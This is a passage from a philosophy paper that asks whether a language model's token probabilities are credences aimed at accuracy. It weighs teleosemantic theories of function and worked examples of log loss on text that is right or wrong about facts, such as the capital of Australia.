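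| Reproduction (Preston) | The product's, once people reproduce it for its true answers | The user's, unless people start reproducing models for this use | The product's, once people reproduce it for its correct estimates |
| Derived functions (Millikan) | The engineers', and the network's by derivation | The user's, since reading a number doesn't produce it | The engineers', and the network's by derivation |
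| Re-optimization (Grzankowski and colleagues) | The engineers', until they retrain the network for truth | The user's, as with WD-40 | The engineers', and the network's, since they optimized it for this |
| Deployment | The engineers' and users', as a standard for the network | The user's, as a standard for the network | The engineers', as a standard for the network |
| Selection in training | The engineers', since the network's function is to predict text | The user's, for the same reason | The network's as well as the engineers', so far as the experts' marks were correct |

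The assistant's engineers chose the loss, so they also intended the network to predict text, but as a means to truth. If the training method has a function of its own, then on Millikan's theory the network derives one function from the engineers' intentions and another from the training method, and it can't perform both when asked about the myth. Training selects only for prediction. As Williams observes, if a probable continuation were false, pretraining would not register that. So when the assistant repeats the myth, it does what training selected it for but not what the engineers ultimately wanted.

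The user who reads 0.90 as a confidence resembles Ruyant's traveller with the wrong map. A user who relied only on how the number looked would not meet Houkes and Vermaas's conditions, but one who had tested the model on many similar questions and found that about 90% of such answers were correct would go some way towards meeting them. The definition of deployment functions does not distinguish between these users. It counts use alongside design and deployment, so it seems to let any user give the number a new function. On Millikan's theory, if a programmer builds a display labelled "chance of being correct", the display has the derived function of showing that chance because the programmer produced it, but the token probability behind it does not have that function.

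In the proxy case, the network's output has the same function whether we go by the designers' intentions or by selection in training, because log loss compared the output with the experts' verdicts. The two criteria may give different results for the citation detector inside the network. No engineer wanted it, and training kept it because citations went with truth in the data. It is hard to say whether its selected function is to pick out citations or true answers, since it picked out true answers by picking out citations. Its deployment function is also unclear. A part has a deployment function if it contributes to what people use the system for, and the detector contributes nothing once every answer cites a source. To call this a malfunction, we have to compare what the detector does now with what it used to do, which brings some history back into the account.

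### What would make accuracy the network's own aim

Defenders of the argument from training can accept that accuracy was first the engineers' aim. A function can come from someone else's purpose and still be real. Trainers want guide dogs to stop at kerbs and reward them for it, but the resulting habit is the dog's own, and its function is to make the dog stop there. Children learn long division because teachers want them to, and the skill is then their own. Developers who choose log loss and the training text are in much the same position as a trainer who chooses the rewards.

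Fred Dretske thought that learning separated such cases from clocks and thermostats. Butlin illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. Eating them is rewarding, so this state comes to cause pecking, and it does so because of its connection with the pellets. For Dretske, the state is then a belief that red pellets are in front of the bird. A thermostat also has a state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating, but an engineer set up that connection. Dretske inferred that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. But a trained network is both designed and taught, and Butlin finds the inference surprising because Dretske had written about networks that learn.

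Two networks can have the same selected functions even if their makers want different things. Suppose two teams train identical networks on the same text in the same way, but one team wants a truthful assistant and the other wants to study common spelling mistakes. The networks' designer functions differ, but their selected functions are the same, because the same effects explain why the same weights persisted. If accuracy about the world is a function of only the first team's network, then that function depends on what the team wants and not on the training.

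Even a function that passes this test might not make a number the network's own credence. A dog can learn to bark when it smells explosives. The bark has a real function, which the dog acquired through its own learning, but it is a signal for the handler. If the dog believes there are explosives in a suitcase, the belief is the internal state that leads it to bark, and that would lead it to lie down beside the suitcase if it had learned to do that instead. A network's token probabilities are like the bark, in that training made them accurate about text and other programs and people then use them.

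Piccinini would set a stricter condition for ownership, requiring that functions serve an organism's own goals. *Rethinking Biological Functions* includes helping others among these goals, so a guide dog's habits could qualify. A pretrained network has no goals of this kind or in Butlin's sense. But the claim that credences aim at accuracy, read as a claim about function, doesn't require a goal, so a weaker condition fits it better. Under this condition, the network itself must use the quantity to guide something it does, and training must have preserved the quantity because its accuracy made that use succeed.

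The token probabilities of a network that has only been pretrained don't meet this condition, since the network itself didn't use them in training. The Othello-playing model's internal record of the board comes closer, because an inaccurate record would presumably have led to worse predictions and a higher loss.

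## Whether a function can fix a degree of belief

The Othello-playing model's record of a square is either right or wrong, so it is fairly easy to see how training could give it the function of matching the board. It is harder to see how a function could require a credence in rain to be 0.7 rather than 0.8. The founders of teleosemantics, which explains representation in terms of function, had all-or-nothing belief in mind. Tang argues in *Intentionality and Partial Belief* that Millikan's version of the theory can't account for degrees of belief.

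If Tang is right, the argument from training faces a problem even if networks have functions of their own, because a function might determine what a number is about without making the number a degree of belief in it.

### The same meal at 0.7 and 0.8

On Millikan's theory, a belief represents the condition that explains how its consumer, the system that uses it, has succeeded in the past. Suppose a belief makes an animal turn right, and turning right has fed the animal's ancestors when there was food on the right. Then the belief represents that there is food on the right.

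The theory can't apply unchanged to every credence, because it would imply that when an animal has a credence of 0.01 in something, that thing is normally true. Tang therefore considers limiting it to credences above some threshold greater than 0.5. But credences of 0.7 and 0.8 that there is food on the right can both make the animal turn right, and either way it eats only if the food is there. The theory assigns both credences the same condition, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Tang adds that if the difference doesn't matter for getting food, it is hard to see why an animal would need credences of different strengths.

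Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defines teleosemantics in basic terms: representations come in families, and the norm that determines what they represent must pair each member of a family with a different condition. A frog's visual signals meet this requirement if the norm pairs each one with a fly in a different place. Credences of 0.7 and 0.8 that there is food on the right belong to one family, but Millikan's theory pairs both with the same condition, food on the right.

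Different credences can lead to different actions. Suppose an animal can turn left or right, and there is food on one side only, worth 10 if it is on the right and 30 if it is on the left. With a credence of 0.7 in food on the right, the animal can expect 7 from turning right and 9 from turning left, so it should turn left. With a credence of 0.8, it can expect 8 from turning right and 6 from turning left, so it should turn right. Tang uses a case like this to raise a second problem. If the animal turns left because its credence in food on the right is 0.7, it eats only if there is no food on the right. So the condition that explains its success can be the opposite of what the credence is about.

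Tang makes a similar objection to Robert Stalnaker's causal theory. Stalnaker compares beliefs to tree rings. Under optimal conditions, a tree has ten rings only if, and because, it is ten years old, and people believe something only if, and because, it is true. Propositions held with a credence of 0.8 ought to be true more often than those held with a credence of 0.7, but the theory doesn't reflect that.

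### Why Tang rejects the repairs

One might try to derive credences from outright beliefs. Millikan's theory would explain the beliefs, and the way beliefs, credences and behaviour affect one another would determine the credences. A similar approach works for desires. If a creature believes that only the left button brings food and keeps pressing it, it presumably wants food. Tang replies by imagining a creature whose standards for belief are so high that it has many credences but hardly any beliefs. Those few beliefs can't determine all its credences. If its desires and behaviour determine them instead, the same explanation should work for us without appealing to outright beliefs.

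Teleosemanticists could also leave credences to a separate theory. David Lewis proposed that people have whatever credences and desires make the best sense of their behaviour according to decision theory. Such a theory would cover certainty as well as lower credences, and it would also cover outright belief if that depends on credences, desires and behaviour. Millikan's theory would then have nothing left to explain, though Tang doesn't claim that it would be refuted. Adopting Lewis's theory wouldn't help the argument from training either, because the theory depends on what an agent does and is disposed to do, regardless of what selected those dispositions.

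J. T. Whyte suggested that a partial belief is about whatever would make the resulting actions succeed if the belief were a certainty. Tang has two objections. A credence of 0.7 could not have a different strength and still be the same state, so it may make no sense to suppose that it were a certainty. And we can't know which certainty to imagine unless we already know what the partial belief is about, which the theory was supposed to explain.

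The repair that Tang finds most natural replaces truth with objective probability, so that a credence of 0.7 would call for an objective probability of 0.7. Tang tests three versions of this repair.

- *Physical probability.* Someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Their credence in heads should be 0.5, but the physical probability is 0 or 1. Nothing has gone wrong with their thinking or their surroundings, so normal conditions can't require a match. A match isn't needed for getting food either, since an animal with a credence of 0.7 can turn right and eat when the probability is 0.75. And it isn't enough, since an animal whose credence matches the probability may gamble on the better food to the left and go hungry.
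- *Support from the evidence.* The evidence about the coin does support heads to degree 0.5. But a person's total evidence supports itself to degree 1, and a sensible person isn't completely certain of it. The objections about food also apply again.
- *Calibration.* On this version, a credence of 0.7 is about whatever is true in 70% of the normal cases in which the animal is in that state. But if the coin in fact has two heads, it lands heads every time someone gives heads a credence of 0.5.

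Loosening the match doesn't help, because if a probability of 0.8 is close enough for credences of both 0.79 and 0.81, the theory gives no way to distinguish them.

### The gazelle at the waterhole

Björnsson's *Strategic content* defends Millikan's theory against a closely related problem. A thirsty gazelle is near a waterhole where there may be lions. It can walk straight up, approach with some caution, approach with great caution or stay away. The table gives Björnsson's illustrative values for each outcome, and the expected values for four likelihoods of lions.

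| Approach | Value if lions | Value if no lions | Expected at 0.05 | Expected at 0.25 | Expected at 0.75 | Expected at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | −20 | 10 | 8.5 | 2.5 | −12.5 | −18.5 |
| Guarded | −2 | 8 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Very guarded | −1 | 6 | 5.65 | 4.25 | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a likelihood of 0.25, for example, the guarded approach has an expected value of 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 8 = 5.5, the highest in its column. If the likelihood of lions is *L*, the expected value is 10 − 30*L* for walking straight up, 8 − 10*L* for the guarded approach and 6 − 7*L* for the very guarded approach. So the gazelle does best to walk straight up if *L* is below 0.10, to be guarded if it is between 0.10 and about 0.67, to be very guarded if it is between about 0.67 and about 0.86, and to stay away if it is higher.

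The gazelle seems to adjust its behaviour to the strength of its evidence, but the evidence doesn't determine how any single visit turns out. Both cautious approaches partly succeed whether or not there are lions, since the gazelle escapes if there are and drinks if there aren't. If a judgement of likelihood represents what the resulting action needs in order to succeed, it seems unable to represent the evidence.

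Björnsson solves this by giving the action a second function. Gazelles have a system that estimates likelihoods from the evidence and uses them to guide behaviour, and that system has survived because its strategy worked better than the alternatives. The system's function is therefore to carry out the strategy, and each approach to a waterhole has the derived function of carrying it out on that occasion. An approach can do this only if the likelihood that guides it fits the evidence. So the judgement that lions are 25% likely has both the concrete content that there are lions and what Björnsson calls a strategic content, that the evidence supports the presence of lions to degree 0.25.

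On Björnsson's account, a judgement of 25% represents that lions are present. This may seem odd, but he replies that when we ask whether a judgement of likelihood is correct, we have its strategic content in mind. Weak evidence of lions can be a very good reason to think that there might be lions, so we don't call that thought mistaken just because there turn out to be none.

This answers part of Tang's challenge. A gazelle can get a drink even if its likelihood doesn't match the evidence, but it hasn't then carried out the strategy properly. The table also shows why the strategy would have been beneficial. If there are lions on 25% of such visits, a gazelle that acts on a likelihood of 0.25 averages 5.5, and one that acts on 0.05 averages 2.5.

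But a gazelle that always faced the choice in the table would still gain nothing by telling 0.7 from 0.8, because the very guarded approach is best at both likelihoods. If it were less thirsty and the values without lions were half as large, it should still approach very guardedly at 0.7, for an expected value of 0.2, but stay away at 0.8, when approaching would be worth −0.2. Over a lifetime of varied choices, almost any difference in likelihood will sometimes matter. Tang's example seems so difficult partly because it considers one action at a time. Gibbard's ticket buyer also needed an exact credence because the price could be anything from nothing to $1.

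### Confidence that pays off over time

According to Björnsson, Millikan herself is more cautious about such judgements. She holds that using rough statistics from past experience to set levels of confidence "pays off over time", because it leaves us better prepared on average. But she denies that an individual claim of likelihood has truth conditions, because no reference class (the group of cases in which we count how often something happens) is privileged. For example, the likelihood of lions at this waterhole tonight depends on whether we count all waterholes, all nights at this one, or only dry nights.

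Björnsson answers that if the practice pays off, something must explain why, and the explanation will involve particular statistics. The judgements represent those statistics, whatever they turn out to be. Björnsson admits that the proposal is programmatic and that its descriptions of the relevant facts are little more than placeholders.

Millikan's view may be enough for the argument from training, which requires a model's numbers to have the function of being accurate. If setting levels of confidence well is a function, a number could have that function even if no single number is true or false. Many philosophers would say the same of human credences, since a credence of 0.7 in rain can be more or less accurate but never true.

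### What a proper scoring rule changes

Neither Tang nor Björnsson discusses scoring rules, but one can infer from their arguments how such a rule could help fix a degree of belief. An animal that turns right gets the same meal whether its credence was 0.7 or 0.8. In pretraining, however, the program calculates the loss from the number itself, so 0.7 and 0.8 lead to different losses whatever happens.

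| Probability given | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if it doesn't | Average if it happens 70% of the time | Average if it happens 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0.526 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.639 | 0.500 |

Giving each number a different loss is not enough to fix a degree of belief. If the event happens, 0.8 does better than 0.7, but 0.99 does better still. Scoring by plain distance from the outcome also gives each number its own penalty, but in the long run it favours certainty. Log loss is strictly proper, so each number has a lower average loss than all the others at exactly one frequency. Bergman's definition requires this kind of pairing, with a separate condition for every member of the family. The gazelle's single waterhole is like a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, where no likelihood does better on average than the true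 frequency but many do just as well.

Gradient descent can make this pairing part of a network's history. In the earlier toy model, each text moved the score for "France" in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the probability. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 in 100 cases, and it happens in 70 of them. Those 70 cases each contribute 0.2 towards raising the score, for a total of 14, and the other 30 each contribute 0.8 towards lowering it, for a total of 24, so the score falls. At 0.7, both totals are 21 (70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7), so the score stays where it is. Weights that produce 0.7 therefore last longer than weights that produce 0.8 because the event happens 70% of the time, which is the sort of explanation a historical account of function needs.

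Tang's question about 0.7 and 0.8 has a good answer, at least for a number that training has scored. Tang objected that an animal can eat when its credence doesn't match the probability, and can go hungry when it does. Success for the animal is a meal on one occasion, but success in pretraining is the lowest average loss over many cases, and a match with the frequency is both necessary and sufficient for that.

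However, it is the training program that distinguishes 0.7 from 0.8 here, and the program is not much like one of Millikan's consumers. The frog's tongue uses a signal about flies to catch them, whereas the training program uses a probability of rain only to correct the network, not to deal with rain or even with the word "rain".

A system can be sensitive to a statistic without representing it. Gross, in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, discusses Ned Block's example of pea plants, whose roots grow differently depending on how much the nutrients vary in different patches of soil. It would be controversial to say that the plant represents this variability. The evidence for representation is better in human vision. In a 2015 experiment that Gross describes, van Bergen and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged the angle of striped patches. The researchers used activity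 in the visual cortex to estimate how precisely the brain had registered the angle on each trial. Greater precision went with less variable judgements, even among trials with the same angle, which suggests that a later stage of processing used the information about uncertainty. *Neural Signaling of Probabilistic Vectors* (2022) argues that patterns of neural firing represent probabilities, instead of merely carrying information about them, when this kind of use leads to successful behaviour. Scoring a model's probabilities does not by itself make the model use them in this way.

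### A frequency, the evidence or a degree of belief

Suppose a model has read the start of a weather report and gives the token "rain" a probability of 0.7. Even if training selected that number because of its size, the number might represent any of three things, all of them about the next token. Whether training also makes the number's correctness depend on the actual weather is a separate problem.

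The model's probability of 0.7 for "rain" might represent a frequency, namely that 70% of such reports continue with "rain". This fits Shea's method in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, where he decides between candidate contents by asking what caused a disposition to become stable. If a rat has learned to run from a certain spot to some food, the habit lasted because of the rat's location, not because of a black dot on the floor there. Similarly, the probability of 0.7 lasted because of the frequency.

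But a record of a frequency is not obviously a credence. Someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, can have a credence of 0.5 in heads while being sure that the physical probability is not 0.5. This is a good reason to doubt the view, held by some philosophers, that talk of credences can be replaced by talk of beliefs about objective probabilities.

Alternatively, the number might represent that the evidence supports "rain" to degree 0.7, like the gazelle's strategic content. With plenty of data, this degree of support is hard to distinguish from a frequency, but with little data the two can differ. If a model has seen ten relevant reports and seven continued with "rain", the probability with the lowest loss on those ten is 0.7. Someone who began by treating every possible frequency as equally likely would conclude from the same reports that the probability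 of "rain" in the next one is 8/12, or about 0.67. Training to reduce the loss on the ten reports therefore selects for the frequency in the data where the two differ.

The argument from training depends on a third possibility, that the number represents that the next token is "rain", and 0.7 is the degree to which the model accepts this. Gross draws the same contrast for people. Someone might have a credence of 0.7 that it is cold, or might believe that the probability that it is cold is 0.7. The belief requires a concept of probability, which young children and some animals may lack even though they can be more or less confident. A language model might likewise have degrees of confidence without representing any statistic. This would fit how the training program works, since it compares the number with one actual token at a time, never with a frequency.

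But that comparison shows only which event the number is scored on, and the program could score a printed forecast on the same event. For 0.7 to be a degree of acceptance, something has to treat the claim that "rain" comes next as more reliable when the number is 0.8 than when it is 0.7.

Bergman would say that we don't always have to choose between contents, because a state can have several if several norms apply to it. Björnsson's concrete and strategic contents are one of Bergman's examples. A token probability might represent both a frequency and the support of the evidence, but neither would make it a degree of belief. Bergman thinks that human beliefs escape this indeterminacy because people use them in so many ways. Someone can use the belief that it is raining for many purposes, but each use normally succeeds only if it is raining. During pretraining, the network doesn't use its output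 probabilities in such varied ways.

### Which cases to count

The frequency that training selects for depends on the reference class, so Millikan's worry applies to networks too. Suppose the training text contains 100 weather reports, half about coastal towns and half about inland ones. "Rain" comes next in 45 of the coastal reports and 25 of the inland ones. If a network ignores location, the best probability it can give "rain" is 0.7 for every report, for an average loss of 0.611. If it uses location, it can give 0.9 for coastal reports and 0.5 for inland ones, which lowers its average loss to 0.509. If it memorizes each report, its loss can fall almost to zero.

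Training therefore favours smaller and smaller classes, as far as the network can distinguish them. Björnsson's reply to Millikan works fairly well here. The first network gives a coastal report 0.7 because its weights treat all the reports alike and 70% of those continued with "rain". This history picks out one class, the texts that the network treats alike. Choosing the class this way also deals with Tang's coin. If a network can't tell stories about two-headed coins from stories about two-tailed ones, and the two are equally common, the class includes both and the frequency of heads is 0.5.

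On this answer, one network can give a coastal report 0.7 and another 0.9, and both numbers can match the frequencies that explain them. The second number is more accurate, and the first would fall short if the function of both networks were to make the loss as low as possible. But so would every other probability below 1 for the actual next token, including the second network's 0.9.

New kinds of text are a harder case. Suppose a user gives the network a report about a mountain town, of a kind absent from its training text, and it gives "rain" a probability of 0.62. The number could derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, as a chameleon's new shade of brown can. But the network has no past frequency for mountain towns that could play the role of the chameleon's background. It combines what it learned from many partly similar texts, and a large network may treat hardly any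 two texts exactly alike. The training history might then rule out 0.1 and 0.95 without settling whether the number should be 0.62 or 0.63.

Bergman compares this limited indeterminacy to vagueness. "Bald" has no sharp boundary, but it clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair, and people use the word without difficulty. Human credences seem to be vague too. Few people who are fairly confident of rain have a credence of exactly 0.62 rather than 0.63, so a function that left the second decimal place open could still be the function of a credence.

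## Whether log loss on text selects for truth or for matching text

The third premise of the argument from training is that log loss selects a model's probabilities for accuracy, but pretraining scores them only against text. A weather report that continues with "rain" usually comes from a place where it rained. When the report is wrong, the loss still depends on the report and not on the weather. The premise supports a conclusion about credences in rain only if selecting for matching reports also, in some way, selects for being right about the weather.

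### What pretraining minimizes

At a given point in a text, let *p*ⱼ be the proportion of such texts that continue with token *j*, and let *q*ⱼ be the model's probability for that token. The model's average log loss at that point is −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *q*ⱼ, which statisticians call the cross-entropy. It has two parts:

−Σ *p*ⱼ ln *q*ⱼ = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ + Σ *p*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ).

The term −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ is the entropy of the text, which measures how varied the continuations are. It doesn't contain *q*, so training can't change it. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text. It is never negative, because ln *y* ≤ *y* − 1 for every positive *y*, with equality only at *y* = 1. If we set *y* = *q*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ, multiply by *p*ⱼ and sum over the tokens, minus the divergence is at most Σ(*q*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ), which is at most zero.

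The loss is therefore lowest when *q* equals *p* for every token. The loss on a whole body of text is an average over the positions in it, so the best possible model gives each token a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text. True and false sentences count towards those frequencies in the same way.

### Canberra scored two ways

Suppose that in some context 60% of texts name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 40% name Sydney. We can score a model's probability for "Canberra" against the city each text names, or against the truth, as if every text had named Canberra.

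| Probability given to "Canberra" | Average log loss against the text | Log loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

A probability of 0.60 gives the lowest loss when scored against the text. That loss, 0.673, is all entropy, and a probability of 0.99 adds a divergence of 1.175. The loss against the truth, however, keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. Both columns use the same strictly proper rule, which ensures that the best probability matches the source of the outcomes. In pretraining, that source is the text.

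The reasonable standard for a model's credence is the best one available given the evidence, which here can be much higher than 0.6. Suppose there are 100 texts, the two cities seemed equally likely beforehand, and each author independently has a 60% chance of naming the right one. Sixty texts for Canberra and forty for Sydney then favour Canberra by a factor of (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,325, so the credence in Canberra should be 0.9997. Authors often copy one another, which weakens the evidence. If the texts contained only ten independent opinions, split six to four, the factor would be 2.25 and the credence 0.69. In both cases, the best forecast of the probability that the next text names Canberra is still 0.6.

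Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. People keep writing "Warsaw", and so does a model that nobody has retrained. The model is now wrong about Poland's capital, but it predicts text as well as before.

### Accurate credences about the next token

A defender of the premise can reply that 0.6 is an accurate probability that the next token is "Canberra". On this view, training selects for accurate credences about text. People can have such credences too. A pollster might be certain that Canberra is the capital but 40% confident that the next person interviewed will say "Sydney". Log loss would be a sensible way to grade the pollster's forecasts.

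This reply saves the premise but weakens the conclusion. We can't infer what the pollster thinks about Australia from the pollster's forecast, and we couldn't infer a model's beliefs about a subject from its forecast of text either.

Credences about what a text will say next and credences about what is true are similar only where writers are rarely wrong. For instance, nearly every text continues "17 × 23 =" with 391, the correct answer.

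### What authors put into text

Another reply is that text carries information about the world because the world affects what people write. They write "rain" partly because it rained. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that even the structure of language reflects the world. For example, people tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that this is not enough. A superintelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, and then impersonates one of the islanders. It can send sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered one and, intuitively, doesn't know what the word means. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have never encountered enriched uranium and have learned about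 it from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

The uranium example shows that a state can be about something its owner knows only through other people's words, but it doesn't show that such a link is enough to make a state about something. Williams points out that people often write about absent, past or fictional things, so words are an unreliable sign that the things they stand for are present. The texts that name Sydney also carry information, but mostly about what people believe.

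In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière require both that a state carry information about something in the world and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information. Text makes the first requirement fairly easy to meet. The second is disputed because log loss compares predictions only with text.

Richer data would not settle whether training selects for truth or for matching the data. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have far more information about the world than a language model has, but training would still compare its predictions with recordings. If the people in them kept saying that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the network would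 score best by predicting that they would say it again.

### Truth as a means to prediction

A third reply is that a network can't predict text well unless it keeps track of the facts and of how reliable different authors are. Suppose half the texts in the Canberra example come from careful authors, 96% of whom name Canberra, and half from careless ones, 24% of whom do. The overall figure is still 60%. The table compares a network that treats all the texts alike with one that can tell the two groups apart by style.

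| Network | "Canberra" in careful texts | "Canberra" in careless texts | Average loss against the text | Average loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all texts alike | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| Tells the authors apart | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.360 | 0.734 |

Telling the authors apart cuts the network's loss on the text by nearly half but raises its loss against the truth. The increase comes from the careless texts, where the network gives the true answer a low probability because their authors will probably write "Sydney".

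The same thing happens with any other figures, as long as the network's probabilities match the frequencies in each group. The penalty −ln *q* rises more and more steeply as *q* falls, so two different probabilities always have a higher average penalty than a single probability halfway between them. When a fact stays the same from text to text, a network that gets better at recognizing authors therefore has a higher average penalty on the true answer.

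But the network might compute its outputs from another number that does follow the facts. Suppose it has an internal quantity *t*, which is near 1 if Canberra is the capital and near 0 if Sydney is, and another quantity *r* for how often authors of a given kind name the right city. With only these two cities to choose from, it can give "Canberra" the probability

*rt* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*).

If *r* is 0.96 for careful authors and 0.24 for careless ones, the outputs are best when *t* is 1, and the average loss is 0.360. If *t* were 0.9, the outputs would be 0.868 and 0.292, and the average loss would be 0.387. Gradient descent would therefore tend to push *t* towards 1, even though the best output for careless texts is 0.24. Training would select *t* for being right about Australia because that helps the network match the text.

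This is the best of the three replies, but it makes a different number, *t*, the candidate for a credence about Australia. Log loss never scored *t* directly, and we would have to find *t* inside the network before we could say anything about it. The example also doesn't show that real networks contain such a quantity.

Even if a network does contain such a quantity, *t* might record what careful authors write rather than the facts. Until the mid-1950s, textbooks said that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when the true number is 46. In a network trained on the textbooks of 1950, the internal quantity that best predicted the text would have favoured 48. Students who learned from those textbooks had false beliefs about chromosomes. To say the same of the network, we would need a reason to treat its internal quantity as a mistake about chromosomes rather than a correct record of the textbooks.

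### Proximate and ultimate functions

In the revised text of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain how a model trained on text could have functions that concern the world. They distinguish the model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Success at predicting the next token depends only on the text, but success at an ultimate function can depend on the world.

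*The Vector Grounding Problem* makes its claim most confidently about models that developers have trained further on human ratings of factual accuracy, and much less confidently about pretraining alone. The original 2023 version offered the claim about pretraining as a speculative possibility, mainly for games. The revised version argues for it at greater length but still calls it controversial. A later blog post about the paper, by the same writers, says only that text prediction may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in domains with formal rules.

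Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining strongly favours internal states that track the underlying causes of the text, because such states are more efficient. There are many more ways of describing the world than there are states of the world to describe. If there are 200 countries and 50 ways of saying what a country's capital is, a network could memorize all 10,000 sentences, or it could learn 200 capitals and 50 wordings, for a total of 250 items.

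The efficiency argument is a good reason to expect a network to separate content from wording, but a weaker reason to expect the content to be facts. A list of 200 word pairs, such as "Australia" and "Canberra", is as short as a list of 200 facts about capitals. If most authors mistakenly thought that Sydney was the capital, the network could store "Australia" with "Sydney" in the same amount of space.

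The case that pretraining selects for tracking the world is stronger for games such as Othello than for ordinary text. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that games are special because they have explicit rules, a fixed set of pieces and positions, and a sharp distinction between legal and illegal moves. Ordinary text has few such rules, so they expect pretraining to select for tracking the world only in limited domains.

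A more important difference between Othello games and ordinary text is that the list of moves determines which pieces are on the board. A network can match texts about Australia by repeating a mistake, but it can't match a complete list of moves by getting the board wrong. So the Othello-playing model shows that predicting a sequence can lead a network to track something beyond the sequence, but it isn't evidence about what happens when the text and the facts disagree.

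The distinction between proximate and ultimate functions also fits pretraining awkwardly. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe ultimate functions as goals that a model achieves by predicting tokens. But a network that tracks the board during pretraining does so as a means to predicting tokens. Tracking the board could still be a function, since heart valves have the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards, even though that is only a means to circulation.

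If tracking the truth is only a means, however, it may conflict with predicting the text well. Hofweber and colleagues think that if a false picture of the world would predict the text better, its falsity would not be a failure. The original version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* contains the beginnings of a reply. Prey animals often react as if a predator were there when it isn't, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. Reacting so readily is useful overall, but each false alarm is still a mistake.

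By the same reasoning, an internal state could have the function of tracking capitals even if an error about one of them happened to help prediction. This reply works only if being right about capitals explains why training kept the state. That is plausible for most capitals, since most texts get them right, but much less plausible for subjects on which most authors are wrong.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a pretrained model a temporary function that concerns the world. If a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as matching colour names to numerical colour codes, the model can often continue correctly without any change to its weights. They think the examples can set a standard of success that depends on the world. But the same ability can lead a model away from the truth, because pretraining rewards continuing a pattern whether or not it is truthful.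 If a prompt shows someone answering that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey and Toronto the capital of Canada, a good predictor should expect the person to answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia.

### Which structure the network exploits

The loss determines which outputs are best, but not how a network computes them. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a "redescription fallacy" of inferring, from the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens, that it does nothing else. A model might, for instance, learn to do arithmetic because that helps it predict text. Millière and Buckner still agree that next-token prediction does not seem suited to giving internal states functions that concern the world. We have to examine a particular network to find out whether it uses a record of the facts.

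Williams considers what such an examination would have to show, starting from the theory that an internal structure can represent something by having a matching pattern of relations. In rats, for example, brain cells called place cells are each most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The pattern among the cells therefore matches the layout of the places, and in some models of navigation the rat's brain uses this match to plan routes.

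Language models contain similar correspondences. Williams describes a study in which Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. But people also use words for similar colours in similar ways, so the activations might correspond to the colours only because they correspond to how people use colour words.

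Correspondences are also very easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't make them represent asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

- *Causal sensitivity.* Later processing must respond to the internal structure. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, but nothing else in the brain responds to those differences, so they represent nothing.
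- *Success relevance.* How well the system performs its task must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the thing it is supposed to represent.

A study by Merullo and colleagues of how language models answer questions about capitals provides some evidence for causal sensitivity. At certain layers, the network added a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the network was processing other countries, it often made the right capital more likely, such as "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia, though in 37% of cases it had no effect. So later processing responded to something like the relation between a country and its capital, but this might be a relation between the words rather than the places.

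Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on the network's task. For a model that has only been pretrained, Williams takes the task to be producing probable continuations. Such a model might still use a record of real capitals as an intermediate step. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the right answer and then adjust it towards a likely mistake. Or it might use no such record and rely on which words tend to occur together.

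Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would alter the activations to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the pairs of words that most often occur together. These pairs sometimes differ, since "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". If the network relies on a record of the facts, matching the real capitals should improve its predictions more. For a pretrained model, better predictions have to mean higher probabilities for the tokens that people write, even when what they write is false.

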